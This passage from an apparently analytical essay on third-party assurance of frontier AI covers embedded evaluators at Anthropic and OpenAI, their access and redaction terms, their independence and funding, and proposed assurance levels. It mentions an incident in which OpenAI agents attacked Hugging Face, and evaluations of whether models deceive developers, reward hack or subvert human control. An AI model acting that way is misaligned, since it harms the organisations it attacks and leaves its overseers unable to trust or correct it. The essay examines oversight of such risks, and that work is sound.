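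Past claims won't help insurers much either, because the AI agents involved may no longer be in use by the time there are enough claims to analyse. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use test results instead, much as some cyber insurers already use penetration tests.

A second weakness is that AIUC-1 has no controls for model providers. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to insurance claims from thousands of companies in the same week. A company could pass every AIUC-1 test and still depend on a developer that had missed a serious problem in training.

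### METR at Anthropic

Outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release, and often saw only the finished version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a model internally for months before release. Whether that is safe depends partly on the developer's own monitoring, which nobody can test from outside.

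Developers also controlled what testers could publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's terms with Anthropic, which allowed the company to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed.

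On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced better terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

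The first results came out three weeks later, and they contain a kind of information that certificates don't provide. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

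They could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An ISO 42001 auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had a process for writing risk reports without noticing the difference between the two versions.

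The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This gives readers more information about what was left out than a certificate, which includes none.

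Redactions can also prolong the lag. If the best evidence on how to measure a risk stays inside one company, it can't help committees elsewhere write a requirement. Cotra (2026) makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and thinks it premature to talk of "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra also thinks developers don't yet make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. This is a fair objection to the term "auditing", but a weaker one to METR's reports, which are an early attempt to find out which claims an outsider can check.

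### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four agreements, each covering a different subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models itself, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

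Under an odd rule in Apollo's terms, its staff can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule could seriously restrict Apollo's work, since interviews are among an ordinary auditor's main sources of evidence, but it also protects readers from rumors.

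METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. METR will have access to versions of the model from different stages of the run and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, the ones that look for deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions frankly:

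- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides a workspace.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
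- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models removes one of the main reasons for having evaluators on site. If Transluce found a problem in such a model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it provides little AI assurance because the findings go mainly to the people being assessed.

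Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week pilot would cover less than half a quarter, although Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

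### Access by consent

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But METR can't fine Anthropic or order it to make changes, as Capital One's regulator could with the bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares offices with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff with such ties.

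Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the complaint. If a company can't veto a report, a bad one will cause it some embarrassment, as would throwing the evaluators out. But this only works while a developer cares about its reputation for safety. One that doesn't can decline to invite evaluators at all, and the pledges cover only the companies that made them. A legal right of access would address Gyges's complaint better than any contract. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

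Money raises the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, but a consulting firm also hopes to sell other work to the companies it assesses. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should have enough money to disagree with a developer.

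Clients also pay their own auditors under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but those auditors must follow professional rules or answer to an accreditation body. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Graded audits and the supply of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe such differences. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is close to the outside testing that developers already allowed, with limited access. The fourth would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all leading developers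 and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Assurance levels should go out of date slowly, because they describe how thorough an audit was rather than which technology it covered. SOC 2 has a simple version of such levels in its two types of report. Levels would also help readers distinguish METR's arrangement with Anthropic from Transluce's with OpenAI, both of which newspapers call "embedded". However, customers may mistake a high level for a good result. A thorough audit can find that a developer is dangerous, just as a Type 2 report can list a dozen exceptions.

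Higher levels of assurance need more qualified people, who are scarce. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. The same people often write the field's papers. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, for example, co-wrote both GovAI's paper and the insurance report. A small field can move quickly, but its members may find it awkward to criticise one another's methods.

The British government tried to address this shortage in a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It planned to convene a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, as steps towards a recognised profession. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Planned private investment is now far larger, with Anthropic and Accenture each expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That may train many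 more evaluators, but they will learn the job at a firm whose client is a developer, which is a good reason to have a code of ethics that neither company wrote.

Training also requires established material to teach. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), from NPR, reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare and that testing a complete agent is still expensive. Cloud auditors had a similar problem, but they could at least learn from published lists of correct settings.

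The shortage of evaluators is easier to manage at AI developers than at their customers. Three providers account for most deployments, so a few dozen good evaluators could examine most of the models that businesses use. Checking every business that connects an agent to one of those models would take far more people, or largely automated tests.
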